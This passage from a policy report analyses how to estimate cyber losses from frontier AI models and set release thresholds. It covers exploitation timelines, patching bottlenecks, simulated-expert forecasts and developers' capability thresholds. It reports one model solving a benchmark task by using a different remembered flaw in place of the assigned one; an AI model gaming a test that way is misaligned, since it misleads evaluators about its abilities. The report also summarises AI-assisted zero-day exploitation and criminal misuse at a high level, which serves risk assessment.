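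It is hard to say how quickly attackers exploit published flaws, because estimates differ widely. VulnCheck's median time from publication to first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. In Carrier Management (2026), Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future gives an average of 24 hours, down from 72 the year before. The two figures can't describe the same set of flaws, and the shorter one probably covers only those that attackers rush to use. In one such case, VulnCheck recorded an attempt 1 hour and 40 minutes after flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller appeared in the US vulnerability database.

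The full version of Garrity's report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), gives a breakdown that is more informative than the median:

| First known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

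The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The median fell mainly because attackers started on fewer very old flaws, which could reflect the large number of new ones available. The number exploited 1 to 31 days after publication was almost as high in half of 2026 as in the whole of 2025, while the number exploited by the day of publication fell slightly. We would expect this shift if attackers were getting better at turning patches into exploits. Earlier registration could also explain the shift. Garrity points out that some flaws get their official entry only after attackers have begun using them, so if vendors now register flaws sooner, some cases would move from the first row to the second.

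### What defenders gain

Defenders use the same models to find flaws. Members of Project Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a patch and the owners of the affected systems install it.

The clearest public record of this bottleneck is Anthropic's ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 217 were marked as fixed in early November, while Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the software's maintainers, which would be a fix rate of about 4%. Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number on the same date, 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, or 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing*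 (2026) explains that this number is higher because it includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. The 12% figure is better because released fixes are what protect users. It is still low, although many of the reports were recent.

The ledger also leaves out most of what large companies do with these models, because they patch their own products without reporting to Anthropic. By November 2026, Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes that year, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Only one of the nearly 1,100 flaws it fixed in November was known to be under attack. A company with thousands of engineers can evidently keep up much better than a volunteer project. The PHP Foundation, by comparison, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

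Volunteers also have to separate the real flaws from the rest. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided. Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they checked for Anthropic, but they checked only a sixth of the total. The 94% also includes flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

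Patching can also break a working system. According to IBTimes Australia's *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026), Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, Nikesh Arora, partly blamed recent outages at large companies on patches and configuration changes. Losses from faulty patches belong in the risk calculation, and they give owners a sensible reason to wait before installing.

Patches can also help attackers, as with any n-day. The php2shell flaws date back to 2012, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*, and no attacks on them before October 2026 are publicly known. Finding and fixing the flaws protected owners who installed the patch, but probably made those who didn't less safe, at least for a while.

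The value of the search depends on how likely attackers were to find the same flaw themselves. That likelihood seems to be rising. OpenSSH's developers report several cases in which someone independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified, and they now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. According to *Significant raise of reports* (wtarreau, 2026), reports to the Linux kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day, and the list now receives duplicate bug reports daily. If researchers with similar models keep finding the same flaws, attackers with such a model probably will too. This increases both the value of fixing a flaw and the danger of delaying the fix.

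In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) used simple mathematical models of patching and exploitation. They found that automating exploits helps attackers more than automating patches helps defenders, but that getting patches installed faster could matter more than either. The evidence from 2026 supports their emphasis on installation. Defenders already know of more flaws than they can fix, and many owners don't install all the patches available, so a model that only finds more flaws will help defenders little in the short run.

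### Subtracting defenders' gains

SaferAI's and GovAI's main calculations both hold defences fixed. To include them, a risk model needs another term:

net marginal loss = losses added by attackers' use of the model − losses avoided by defenders' use of it

The losses avoided by finding flaws can be estimated as the losses that attacks on those flaws would have caused, multiplied by the share of exposed systems that get the fix before an attack. Finding flaws that attackers would never have discovered avoids no losses, so the total is not proportional to the number of flaws found. If publishing a patch leads to attacks on people who don't install it, those losses should be subtracted from the total.

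The answer can change with time. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers using the model cause an extra $300 million of damage each quarter, and that defenders use it to find flaws that would otherwise have led to losses of $1 billion a quarter. The second column combines writing and installing the patches.

| Quarter | Share of these losses that patches prevent | Losses avoided | Net marginal loss | Running total |
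|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $100 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| 2 | 25% | $250 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| 3 | 40% | $400 million | −$100 million | $150 million |
| 4 | 60% | $600 million | −$300 million | −$150 million |

Over six months the model does $250 million of net harm, and over a year it does $150 million of net good. Halstead and Righetti suggest that developers setting capability thresholds should count expected costs over about 6 to 12 months. In this example the result changes from net harm to net good within that range, so an estimate of net risk means little without the period it covers.

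As with uplift, defenders' gains depend on the baseline. If defenders could have found most of these flaws with a model they already had, only the rest count as a gain from the new one. If the figure for losses from attacks comes from real data, such as the number of breaches after a release, it already reflects whatever defenders did, so subtracting their gains would count them twice.

A single total can also hide large differences between systems. Browsers that update themselves may be safer within weeks of a model's release. The refrigeration controllers, whose manufacturer stopped issuing patches in March, can only become less safe unless their owners replace them or take them off the internet. It would be better to do the subtraction separately for systems that update automatically, systems patched by hand and systems that nobody patches.

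Even where defenders eventually get ahead, they may not stay ahead. A stronger model can find flaws that the previous one missed, which gives defenders more to fix and attackers more to target. If developers release such a model every few months, conditions could resemble the first two quarters of the table most of the time.

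## How accurate are the estimates?

Nobody has yet compared SaferAI's or GovAI's loss estimates with what attackers later did. GovAI's estimates can't be checked until somebody shows that a model meets the condition they assume. For now, we can only ask how the estimates might be wrong. The inputs may be bad guesses, the formula may leave out something important, or the evidence may be out of date.

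The published ranges mostly account for errors in the estimated inputs. SaferAI's range for ransomware losses, for example, comes only from varying the inputs, so leaving a factor out of the formula doesn't widen the range, even if that factor is important.

### How far the experts disagree

The nine human experts in SaferAI's Delphi study disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues note that the greater disagreement about quantities may partly arise because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of groups has no upper limit. The disagreement still matters because most of the potential for very large losses comes from the quantities.

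Some experts also seem to have misjudged their own uncertainty. If everyone has the same information, an expert who is far from the rest of the group should probably give a wide range. For each expert, Murray and colleagues correlated the width of the ranges with the distance between the expert's best guesses and the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so at least one expert was about as confident when disagreeing with everybody as when agreeing. (The whole group could of course be wrong together.)

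A few answers look like mistakes. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Each expert supplies a ninth of the simulated results, so a single mistake can noticeably change the total.

GovAI's survey had even fewer experts. Six completed the first wave and four answered the second. Halstead and Righetti chose the experts partly because they were easy to reach. Most questions were about a hypothetical test result, so nobody can ever score those answers for accuracy.

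### Language models as experts

SaferAI's simulated experts can be compared with human experts only in the ransomware scenario. There, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If two inputs are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower, which helps explain why the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues accept that their simulated results may all be too low.

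The simulated experts also contradicted themselves. They sometimes expected less help from a model that could solve a harder task, even though they were told that such a model could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have helped them be consistent.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, which Fritz had also worked on, with other models. Five copies of a model play different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate with reasons, another copy summarises the answers without naming anyone, and the five then revise their estimates. With GPT-5.1, the study took about 11 minutes and cost $11.

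The table shows the answers for attackers whose AI can do essentially everything in the benchmark. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year | Total attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (SaferAI) | 18 | 250 | 4,500 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,400 |
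| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 158,000 |

The Sonnet figures are modes (most likely values) and the other panels' are medians, but this difference can't explain a 35-fold gap between two Claude models. Simulated experts therefore aren't generally cautious, and their estimates depend on which model simulates them. Their written reasons don't explain the gap either. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both listed constraints such as police attention and a saturated market, but set very different upper limits.

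Estimates from five personas running on one model are also far from independent. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panel had seen its feedback, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore regard disagreement between models as a better sign of uncertainty than the spread of final estimates within a panel.

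Feedback can even remove a correct answer. In the briefing, 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The question about the average ransom could mean either the average among those who pay or the average over all victims, which is $165,000. Four of the five panellists on each model started from $165,000, while the human experts used $550,000. One Opus 4.1 panellist read the question as intended and first answered $575,000, but cut this to $275,000 after seeing that it was far above the others. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panellist started within 6% of $550,000.

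Agreement with human experts is a weak test because human panels don't always agree. In an earlier SaferAI study on malware, two panels of experts answered the same questions, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were only 5 points from those of one panel.

### Predicting scores and predicting harm

Lorenz and Fritz tested accuracy on benchmark scores, where the correct answers are known. They hid one AI agent's score, showed the panel the scores and descriptions of the others, and asked for an estimate of the hidden one. They repeated this for 20 agents on Cybench and 23 on CyberGym, which tests whether agents can trigger known flaws. For BountyBench, they hid one entry at a time in a table of ten agents' scores on three types of task.

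Predictions from the two strongest commercial models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the other agents' average score. Their correlations with the true scores were between 0.91 and 0.98. The BountyBench correlations somewhat overstate accuracy, because agents are much better at patching flaws than at finding them, and predicting that difference raises a panel's correlation. Within a single type of task, the correlation averaged 0.71.

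The predictions also relied on knowledge of the agents and benchmarks. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld their names, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero. Guessing near the average produces this result, since hiding a strong agent's score lowers the average of the rest. Memorised scores don't seem to explain the good results, because the models' errors on Cybench were about three to four times larger without the other agents' scores.

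But filling a gap in a table of scores is much easier than estimating harm, because there is no similar table of the losses caused by earlier models. A panel could also predict every score correctly without knowing anything about how criminals choose victims. Lorenz and Fritz would reject the method if it failed the test, but they don't treat passing as proof that the risk estimates are right.

The panels made their largest error on CyberGym when the hidden agent was better than all the others, so they had to extrapolate. A company assessing its newest model is usually in that position. Even for scores, the panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A simulation that treats such ranges as 90% intervals will produce a distribution of losses that is too narrow.

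### Adding up factors or asking for the total

A formula can be wrong even if every input is right. One way to look for such errors is to ask people for the total directly and compare their answers with the formula's result. Respondents to GovAI's survey estimated both the inputs and the total, so the two can be compared. The table gives yearly worm losses without further progress in AI.

| Method | Experts | Superforecasters |
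|---|---|---|
| Formula, at $10 billion per attack | $3.8 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Chances of different yearly totals | $15 billion | $10 billion |

The first row is a rough calculation from the median answers. For comparison, WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion. Averaged over about 17 years, that is $0.65 billion a year, or on the order of $1 billion.

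The formula and the first direct question agree fairly well. The bottom row is far higher, though it comes from the same group of people. This may be because of how Halstead and Righetti asked the question. Respondents gave a probability for each of several ranges of damage. The researchers then calculated an expected total, which respondents could correct. The median superforecaster gave a 35% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion, which adds at most $350 million to the expected total. The same group's median for damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion was 0.1%, which adds between $1 billion and $10 billion. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but in this range the difference can change the expected total by billions of dollars a year.

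Halstead and Righetti doubt the $10 billion and $15 billion baselines because they expect the largest attacks to account for most worm damage, so smaller worms shouldn't add much to the historical total. The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because even if there were a 0.1% chance each year of a worm costing trillions, there would be a 98% chance of not seeing one in 17 years. A better reason for doubt is their own review of worst cases, which put a rough upper limit at $150 billion.

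If the baselines are too high, the totals under Elite Exploit Uplift, $67 billion a year for experts and $33 billion for superforecasters, are probably too high as well. So are the marginal losses of $52 billion and $23 billion, which are the totals minus the baselines. The ratios of total to baseline may be more reliable. They are about 4.5 for experts and 3.3 for superforecasters, so with a baseline of $1 billion a year, the marginal loss would be $3.5 billion or $2.3 billion.

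Using the ratio works only if respondents exaggerated both totals by about the same factor. If the experts had instead added the same $14 billion to both, the $52 billion difference would still be right. The ratio seems safer because answers to the question about a $10 billion worm gave similar ratios, 3.5 and 3, from much more plausible baselines.

Splitting a question into parts can also compound errors. Suppose an attack has nine steps, and the estimated chance of success at each is 10% too high or too low at random. The errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by about a third. But if all nine estimates are 10% too high, the product is about 2.4 times the true value (1.1⁹). Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that splitting up a question can improve accuracy, but also that simple models usually do at least as well as complex ones when data are scarce. They used three main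 factors, while SaferAI's ransomware model uses nine steps just to estimate the chance of success.

Krys, a SaferAI researcher, defends the narrower questions on the grounds that experts find them easier to reason about. One objection is that experts who agree on every part but not on the total may disagree about the formula for combining the parts, and the researchers have then settled that disagreement for them. Krys replies that these experts may instead have had different attacks in mind when asked for the total. Asking experts to explain any gap between their own total and the one calculated from their narrower answers would show which explanation is right.

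### Out-of-date evidence

GovAI's respondents also predicted when Elite Exploit Uplift would arrive. The study's summary gives medians of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while the main text gives 2032 and 2030. The main text attributes its figures to the first wave of the survey, in July and August 2025. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, covered only attackers' abilities and willingness, so it doesn't seem to explain the difference.

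The forecasts soon looked outdated. When the survey was done, models were good at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a few months later, and Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative. The forecasts haven't been shown to be wrong, because nobody has tested whether a quarter of lone professionals can write elite exploits with a model's help. But after GPT-6 Astra's exploit chain, it would be surprising if reaching that threshold took until 2029.

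Forecasts about biology were also wrong about how soon language models would gain some abilities. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the risk of human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the research, reports that respondents didn't expect those abilities before 2030, but that some had already arrived.

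The 1.5% figure is an estimate of what would happen if models gained the ability, so it can still be right even though the ability came earlier than forecast. So it makes sense for a developer to rely on that estimate and test its own model for the ability, rather than plan around the forecast year.

Data about attackers also go out of date. Much of SaferAI's baseline comes from the previous two or three years, and criminals change their methods faster than that. For example, the ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt files, but now increasingly just steals them. SaferAI's ransomware model counts an attack without encryption as a failure. Removing the encryption step would raise the estimated chance of success from 6.4% to 8%, but the damage per attack would presumably fall, because victims would have less to recover.

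Simulated experts may be most useful here because they can redo a study whenever the evidence changes. Lorenz and Fritz tried this with a 2019 study of sea-level rise. Adding ice measurements from after 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%. This shows that the estimates are easy to update and respond to new evidence, but we can't yet tell whether they became more accurate.

### Are numbers worth having?

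Critics of quantification worry that numbers make estimates look more certain than they are. Halstead and Righetti concede that people may give an estimate too much weight simply because it is a number, and they have low confidence in their own estimates.

Rare, extreme losses make the estimates even less reliable. SaferAI asked experts for a best guess and a plausible range, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people can't easily judge extreme events this way, and suggest modelling them separately. If one attack in a thousand causes most of the damage, a range that leaves it out will give the wrong average. GovAI asked about extreme losses, and the trillion-dollar answers show how hard they are to estimate.

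Inputs that rise and fall together are another problem. Suppose the number of attackers and their chance of success are each equally likely to be half or double the best guess. If the two are independent, the loss has a 25% chance of being four times the central estimate. If they always move together, as they might if both depend on how good the model is, that chance is 50%, and the average loss rises from about 1.6 to 2.1 times the central estimate. SaferAI captures part of this by taking all the inputs in each simulated round from the same expert, but this would miss any connection that isn't reflected in differences between experts.

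Halstead and Righetti reply that unaided judgement, the main alternative, has biases too, and that numbers at least make them visible. In their own survey, the researchers, experts and superforecasters roughly agreed on the size of the risk but not on where it comes from. If the researchers and superforecasters had only called the risk "significant", nobody would have noticed that they put the willingness of criminal groups at 4% and 90% respectively.

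This is a convincing reason to publish the inputs but a weaker reason to rely on the total, because people who disagree that much about the parts may have reached similar totals by luck.

### Which input to measure next

Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain inputs matter most to the result. The simplest version fixes one input at a time, as if we knew it exactly, and checks how much the range of the result narrows. The table shows this for an invented estimate with three independent inputs. The top of the range is 8 times the bottom for the number of attackers, 4 times for the damage per attack and 3 times for the chance of success.

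| What we know exactly | Top of the loss range divided by the bottom |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 |
| Chance of success | 12 |
| Damage per attack | 11 |
| Number of attackers | 6 |

If the inputs have roughly lognormal distributions, the squares of the logarithms of these factors add to give the square of the logarithm of the overall factor. With all three inputs uncertain, that logarithm is √((log 8)² + (log 4)² + (log 3)²), which gives an overall factor of about 15. Counting the attackers would reduce the uncertainty far more than a perfect trial of their success rate.

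SaferAI used a more general measure, Borgonovo's delta, which compares the whole distribution of losses before and after fixing an input. A delta of zero means that knowing the input wouldn't change the distribution. Murray and colleagues found that the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so no single measurement would make SaferAI's estimates precise. The method can't detect factors missing from the model, so it can't measure the value of studying defenders' reactions, which the model leaves out.

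Some inputs can't be measured, and measuring others wouldn't change anyone's decision, so the most uncertain input isn't always the best one to measure. In GovAI's estimate, the willingness of states is very uncertain, but no experiment could settle it. It is much easier to test whether a language model can build the parts of a worm other than the exploit. For lone professionals, the estimated marginal loss changed more than tenfold depending on the answer.

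## At what level of estimated risk should a model not be released?

Deciding whether to release a model requires both an estimate of yearly losses and a limit on how much loss is acceptable. A risk threshold defines this limit as a probability and a size of harm, such as a 1% chance per year of an attack that costs $10 billion. Most developers instead use capability thresholds. These are levels of model ability, such as writing a working browser exploit without help, at which the developer commits to extra safeguards or restrictions.

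A developer can check a capability threshold by testing the model. To check a risk threshold, it also has to estimate how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. But a model that reaches a given capability threshold may add a lot of risk or only a little, depending on what attackers already have.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, discusses two other options in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train the model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk. An outcome threshold is based on how much the model would help to bring about a specified harmful scenario. The Forum finds that capability thresholds are the most common kind for cyber risk. It considers them a better guide to risk than compute and easier to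 measure than risk itself, because estimates of future risk are too uncertain to apply reliably.

### The developers' thresholds

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, collected the main definitions in January 2026. Four of the developers define their thresholds like this:

| Developer and document | Level | What the model can do |
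|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | High | It removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations |
| OpenAI, same document | Critical | With no human help, it finds zero-days and writes "exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or it invents and carries out whole new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
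| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Cyber uplift level 1 | It gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | None given | It can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example with new chains of zero-day exploits |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Critical | It helps a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow |

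None of these definitions contains a probability or a sum of money. Google DeepMind's comes closest to a risk threshold, because expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. But without numbers for "sufficient" and "severe", two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has reached the level.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations without assigning them a risk level, and Halstead and Righetti report that its 2026 policy omits cyber risk. Jackson and colleagues point to a separate Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts AI-enabled cyber offences into risk tiers. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, evidently without needing a formal cyber threshold to do so.

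OpenAI was still using the definition of Critical in the table when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it is rewriting the framework. Much of the document dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document the safety of each large training run before continuing it. OpenAI's long-term goal is for these documents to be safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk backed by evidence, as in aviation and nuclear power. It was still working on a framework for them. A safety case would be a natural place for an estimate of expected losses.

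The Frontier Model Forum finds that most developers' thresholds are based on whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or can carry out an entire attack on its own. The thresholds generally leave out skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. A threshold that considers only beginners would miss the damage a state could do with a better model.

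### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best model in July 2026, at High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and it released the model two days later.

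OpenAI's framework permits the release of a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The rating therefore triggers stronger safeguards, both during development and at release, but does not ban release. By contrast, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release.

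The most convincing evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from two laboratory trials against real software. OpenAI's experts could supervise the model but not give it ideas. Astra got a goal, the source code, some standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (helper agents working in parallel).

One target was a browser. In 29 hours, Astra found several zero-days and chained them into an exploit that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The other target was the kernel of a hardened operating system. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find new flaws in it and write an exploit that turns a limited account into a powerful one.

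The benchmark scores are weaker evidence, especially Astra's 100% on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw from memory to run its own code. Memory is much less likely to explain the results on Sandbox Bench, an internal test of 22 targets, because all but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. Astra broke into 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol into one.

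The outside tests were less clear. Astra solved 86 challenges for Irregular, including zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. OpenAI's own experts had reported success against two hardened targets, perhaps because they let the model work for longer or defined "hardened" differently.

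Whether Astra can exploit "many hardened" systems depends on what "many" and "hardened" mean. OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher level, since a test can only establish the minimum a model can do. But a company keener to avoid that level could have chosen High based on the same results.

OpenAI's published reasons for the rating all concern what Astra can do. When OpenAI designed the safeguards, it also considered three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit for a widely used system that could power a worm, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, it assessed whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort that attackers need. OpenAI describes this uplift without numbers, and it gives no probability for any scenario, no number of attackers and no expected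 loss.

OpenAI may have an internal estimate of the losses. Its leaders used an internal report when they decided that the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI has published only a summary, partly because the details could help attackers. But it could have published a loss estimate without revealing those details. Halstead and Righetti estimated extra losses of $1 billion to $10 billion a year for a scenario close to OpenAI's worm scenario.

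Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also classifies GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. The rating needs little separate evidence, because GPT-6 Cyber is based on Astra and did better on most of the tests. OpenAI sells Astra to the public but offers GPT-6 Cyber only to selected, approved customers. Since both models have the same rating, OpenAI must have used something else to decide who gets access.

### Two proposals for better thresholds

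The Frontier Model Forum recommends starting from the worst outcomes, such as another NotPetya. A developer would write down who attacks, which flaws they use and what each stage of the attack involves. It would then test whether the model helps with the stages that attackers find hardest. For a fast worm, this would probably mean measuring how many more people can write elite exploits with the model's help.

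The Forum suggests deciding which models need close attention by first checking how much computation was used to train them, then comparing each new model with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed. This would save a lot of work on models that are no better than existing ones. But the reference model should be a fixed older one, so that small gains don't add up unnoticed.

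The Forum's approach would measure uplift and automation, but it doesn't specify how much of either is acceptable. Most frameworks refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Forum acknowledges that in practice each developer has to judge what these words mean. The Forum also leaves open whether a small improvement for thousands of beginners should count for more than a large improvement for one group. A loss estimate can resolve this by expressing both in dollars.

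Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, so that a developer can tell when it is getting close to one. They propose Bayesian networks, the kind of model SaferAI uses, to estimate the probability of harm using benchmarks, experts' attempts to misuse the language model, and data about real attacks. The threshold would apply to that probability rather than to any single test score.

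This would let a developer consider evidence that a test can't provide. For example, Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Such cases are direct evidence of who uses a model and what they achieve with it, but they wouldn't change a threshold that depends only on benchmark scores.

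Jackson and colleagues don't propose a specific limit. Their only worked example is phishing, where a model contributes convincing messages, personal details about the target and high volume. Exploit writing would need a different network, and its problems would be much the same as SaferAI's, because someone would still have to guess the quantities that no test measures.

### From a loss limit to a test score

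SaferAI's ransomware scenario can illustrate how to turn a loss limit into a threshold for test scores. Suppose a developer will accept losses of up to $150 million a year from this kind of attack. The most likely loss was $103 million with late-2025 AI and $196 million with AI that had saturated both benchmarks. If the loss rises in a straight line between these two points, it reaches the limit at

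(150 − 103) ÷ (196 − 103) ≈ 0.51

which is about halfway. SaferAI's late-2025 level was 20 of Cybench's 40 tasks and 14 of 47 ranked BountyBench tasks. Halfway from there to the top is about 30 tasks on each test, so that would be the capability threshold.

This answer depends almost entirely on using the most likely loss. The next table repeats the calculation for other points in the same distribution. SaferAI published the first, second and last rows. The median and average are rough estimates from a lognormal curve, a common shape for skewed quantities, fitted to the two ends of the range.

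| Yearly loss used for the limit | Late-2025 AI | Saturated | Where it crosses $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $8.8 million | $30 million | Never |
| Most likely value | $103 million | $196 million | 51% of the way |
| Median | About $120 million | About $290 million | 15% of the way |
| Average | About $450 million | About $770 million | Already over |
| 95th percentile | $1.75 billion | $2.9 billion | Already over |

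With the same model, experts and limit, a developer could conclude that it should have acted in 2025, that it doesn't need to act yet, or that it will never need to act. A rule of "no more than $150 million a year" is therefore unusable unless it specifies a quantile or the average. The shape of the line between the two points matters much less. If the loss grew by a constant percentage with each step instead of a constant amount, the most likely value would cross the limit at 58% of the way between them rather than 51%.

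The average is the obvious choice if the limit is meant to apply to expected losses, since an expected loss is an average. A high percentile is more cautious and gives developers a reason to improve the estimate, because better data about attackers would narrow the range and bring the 95th percentile down, even if the model stayed the same. A low percentile would give a company that wants to release its model a reason not to collect better data, because the figure is lower when the developer knows less.

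Using the halfway point also means assuming that scores on both tests rise together. Since the Cybench score hardly affects the estimated loss, the threshold would depend almost entirely on the BountyBench score.

The $150 million also covers just one scenario, so a developer that wanted to limit the total from all cyberattacks would have to divide that total among many scenarios in advance.

### What the limit should cover

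**How large a harm counts.** California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models that took effect in 2026, defines catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks, but it doesn't forbid them to release a model. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the order of $100 billion. The NotPetya cyberattack caused about $10 billion in damage, which is well above California's figure but far below OpenAI's. OpenAI could therefore correctly decide that a model won't cause severe harm, as its framework defines it, even if the model makes another attack that damaging likely.

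Neither figure is a complete risk threshold, because neither includes a probability. An expected loss of $150 million a year could mean a 15% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack or a 0.15% chance of a $100 billion one. A limit on single incidents also ignores frequent small losses. A typical ransomware attack on a small firm costs less than $1 million, so thousands of them could cost billions in total, even though each loss would be far below the amount in the legal definition.

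**Total or marginal risk.** Ransomware attacks in SaferAI's scenario would cost about $102 million a year with no help from AI. If the $150 million limit applies to total risk, these attacks account for about two thirds of it before anyone releases a model, while a limit on marginal risk leaves the full $150 million for harm that a model adds. A limit on total risk makes little sense for a single company, because it can block a harmless model when existing attacks already exceed the limit. A government might still want a limit on total risk to know when the combined effect of many models has become intolerable.

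Marginal risk is the better measure for a release decision. The comparable figures are $102 million without AI and about $260 million with late-2025 AI, so the increase is about $158 million, just over the limit.

Halstead and Righetti favour counting costs over about 6 to 12 months. One reason to keep the period short is that a model's marginal risk usually disappears once attackers can get something just as good elsewhere. Suppose a model adds $25 million of losses a month for six months, until an equally capable open-weight model appears. The total of $150 million is exactly the limit of $150 million a year if averaged over one year, but only $30 million a year if averaged over five. A developer could therefore get almost any model under the limit by averaging over a long enough period.

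The period should probably be longer for an open-weight release, because the developer can't take the model back if the estimate is wrong. A company that sells access can stop at any time, so it can review its decision every few months and use what it has learned from actual attacks.

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to weigh a model's benefits to defenders too. Meta builds these benefits into one of its thresholds, which concerns a model that can find and exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders find and patch them. If defenders are faster, the model doesn't meet this condition.

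Subtracting defenders' gains from attackers' gains is right in principle, but it adds another uncertain number that a developer could estimate too optimistically. To guard against this, the developer could use a high percentile for the added losses and a low one for the losses that defenders avoid. It should also publish the two figures separately, because a net loss of zero can hide serious harm to owners who can't patch quickly.

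### A margin for progress between tests

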